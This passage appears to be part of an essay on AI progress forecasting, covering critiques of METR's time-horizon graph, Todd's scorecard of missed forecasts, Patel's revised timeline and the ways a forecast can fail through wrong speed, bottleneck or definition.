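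Part of the gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR uses the time a skilled programmer would need, but an expert who already knows the project might finish up to ten times faster. If the company figures use the expert's time, a tenfold correction would leave gaps of only three or four times. That is close to Redwood Research's estimate that AI's horizon is two to three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies than on METR's benchmark.

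A fixed gap delays the forecast without changing its shape. Even a 33-fold gap is only five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, though Redwood Research doesn't see its own gap growing quickly. If Naam is right, adding 20 months won't fix the forecast, because the delay will keep getting longer. But he relies on a few months of data from one company, adjusted for the quality of the requests.

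Redwood Research found that on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, AI's time horizon was about 20 times longer than on METR's benchmark. The group had expected it to be about four times longer. Because the horizon varies with the kind of task, a forecast based on it depends on which kind of work limits AI research.

Other critics object to the way METR builds the graph. The essayist Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points to METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work, such as that the AI never deals with other agents and that few tasks penalize mistakes. He also thinks the people whose times METR used were too few and too similar. The cognitive scientist Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that METR's main graph uses a 50% success threshold and covers only software. Kokotajlo has accepted some of these problems. He also noticed that,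 because of the way METR fits its curve, a model that gets strictly better at some tasks can end up with a shorter horizon.

These are good reasons not to treat the horizon as a measure of general ability, but weaker reasons to expect slower progress, because the benchmark was just as artificial while the horizon was rising.

### Todd's scorecard

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd checked forecasts from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting political events, and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, though reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked well.

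| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
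| Solving a problem like a Millennium Prize problem | Todd: 7% by December 2027 | Solved in September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts were among the more bullish on both tests. Two of the reasons he gives for his misses are mistakes about speed. Early in 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is the same mistake as averaging a two-year theory and a twelve-year theory. He had also misread how benchmark scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%.

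He was wrong about mathematics because he misjudged a missing ability. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, but AI crossed it quickly.

The scorecard is good evidence that forecasters, on average, underestimated the pace of progress. But most of their misses follow from the same event, the speeding up of progress after 2024, so they are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be. Success over 18 months also shows little about forecasts of superintelligence, which nobody can score yet. Todd and most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have had a large effect on economic growth or employment by now. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

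### Patel's new date

Patel's forecast moved in the same direction as the AI Futures group's, at about the same time. In 2025 he gave even odds of AI that learns on the job by 2032. In November 2026 he wrote that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

Patel does not think that researchers have solved the memory problem, since GPT-6 still could not work as his video editor. But he argues that AI may be only months, and at most a couple of years, from matching the best people at AI research, and that automated research would then make a great deal of progress within a year. On this path, AI research would have to produce, among other things, the ability to learn on the job, which in 2025 he had expected to come first.

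AI's success in mathematics persuaded Patel that this order was possible. He attributes that success to persistence and to connecting ideas from different fields, and he thinks AI research depends on the same things. His example is the transformer, which its inventors published in 2017. Other researchers had already found that attention, its central mechanism, let a network pass information across long texts. His friend Sholto Douglas believes someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier by putting the existing pieces together. Because AI companies need working methods more than theories, Patel thinks a machine that tried many ideas would be more useful to them than it is to mathematics.

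The argument is weakest where ideas are hard to test. Unlike an idea in mathematics, a training method may need a large experiment to check. In Epoch AI's test, models that could run such experiments still fell far short of a recent human method. Good research judgement may also come from years of experience on particular projects, in which case the memory problem would matter again.

Patel's change of view is therefore weak evidence about memory. It does show that a forecast can move by years when a forecaster still sees the same bottleneck but decides there is a way past it.

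### What a missed forecast reveals

A forecast can fail because the forecaster assumed the wrong bottleneck, speed or definition, and each error needs a different remedy.

If a forecast was wrong about speed, the quantities in it develop as expected, but earlier or later than predicted. In Cotra's forecast, the clearest example, effective compute did drive progress as she had said, but it grew much faster than she had assumed. Because she had published each input separately, critics could find the faulty one and replace it. They can't correct a survey median this way because it isn't calculated from separate inputs of that kind.

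When the inputs and the result don't match, a forecast has assumed the wrong bottleneck. The researchers who predicted that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2054 presumably expected it to lack an ability that it turned out not to need, or that it acquired quickly. The opposite would happen if compute and benchmark scores grew as forecast but AI still could not do a year-long project, which Naam thinks is already the case.

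A wrong definition is harder to notice, because the forecast may still come true exactly as stated. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania concedes that forecasters who said AI would improve very fast have been right, but asks where the economic growth and the job losses are. Sarma and colleagues separate three dates that people often confuse: when a capability first exists, when businesses use it widely, and when its effects show up in the economy. American factories took two to four decades to become more productive after they began to install electricity, although AI has spread much faster.

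An early miss may also be bad luck, since something with a 4% chance should happen about one time in 25. This explanation is weaker for the AI Futures group, because it got the central quantity in its model wrong.

The forecast for 2027 will be a better test than most because the group also predicted intermediate steps. Suppose 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher. If AI has made programmers eight times as fast and the figure is still rising, the group probably had the speed wrong. If AI writes all the code but people still choose the experiments, and progress has hardly sped up, research judgement was the bottleneck. If a company would rather lose its programmers than its AI but still employs them, the problem was the definition of "automated".
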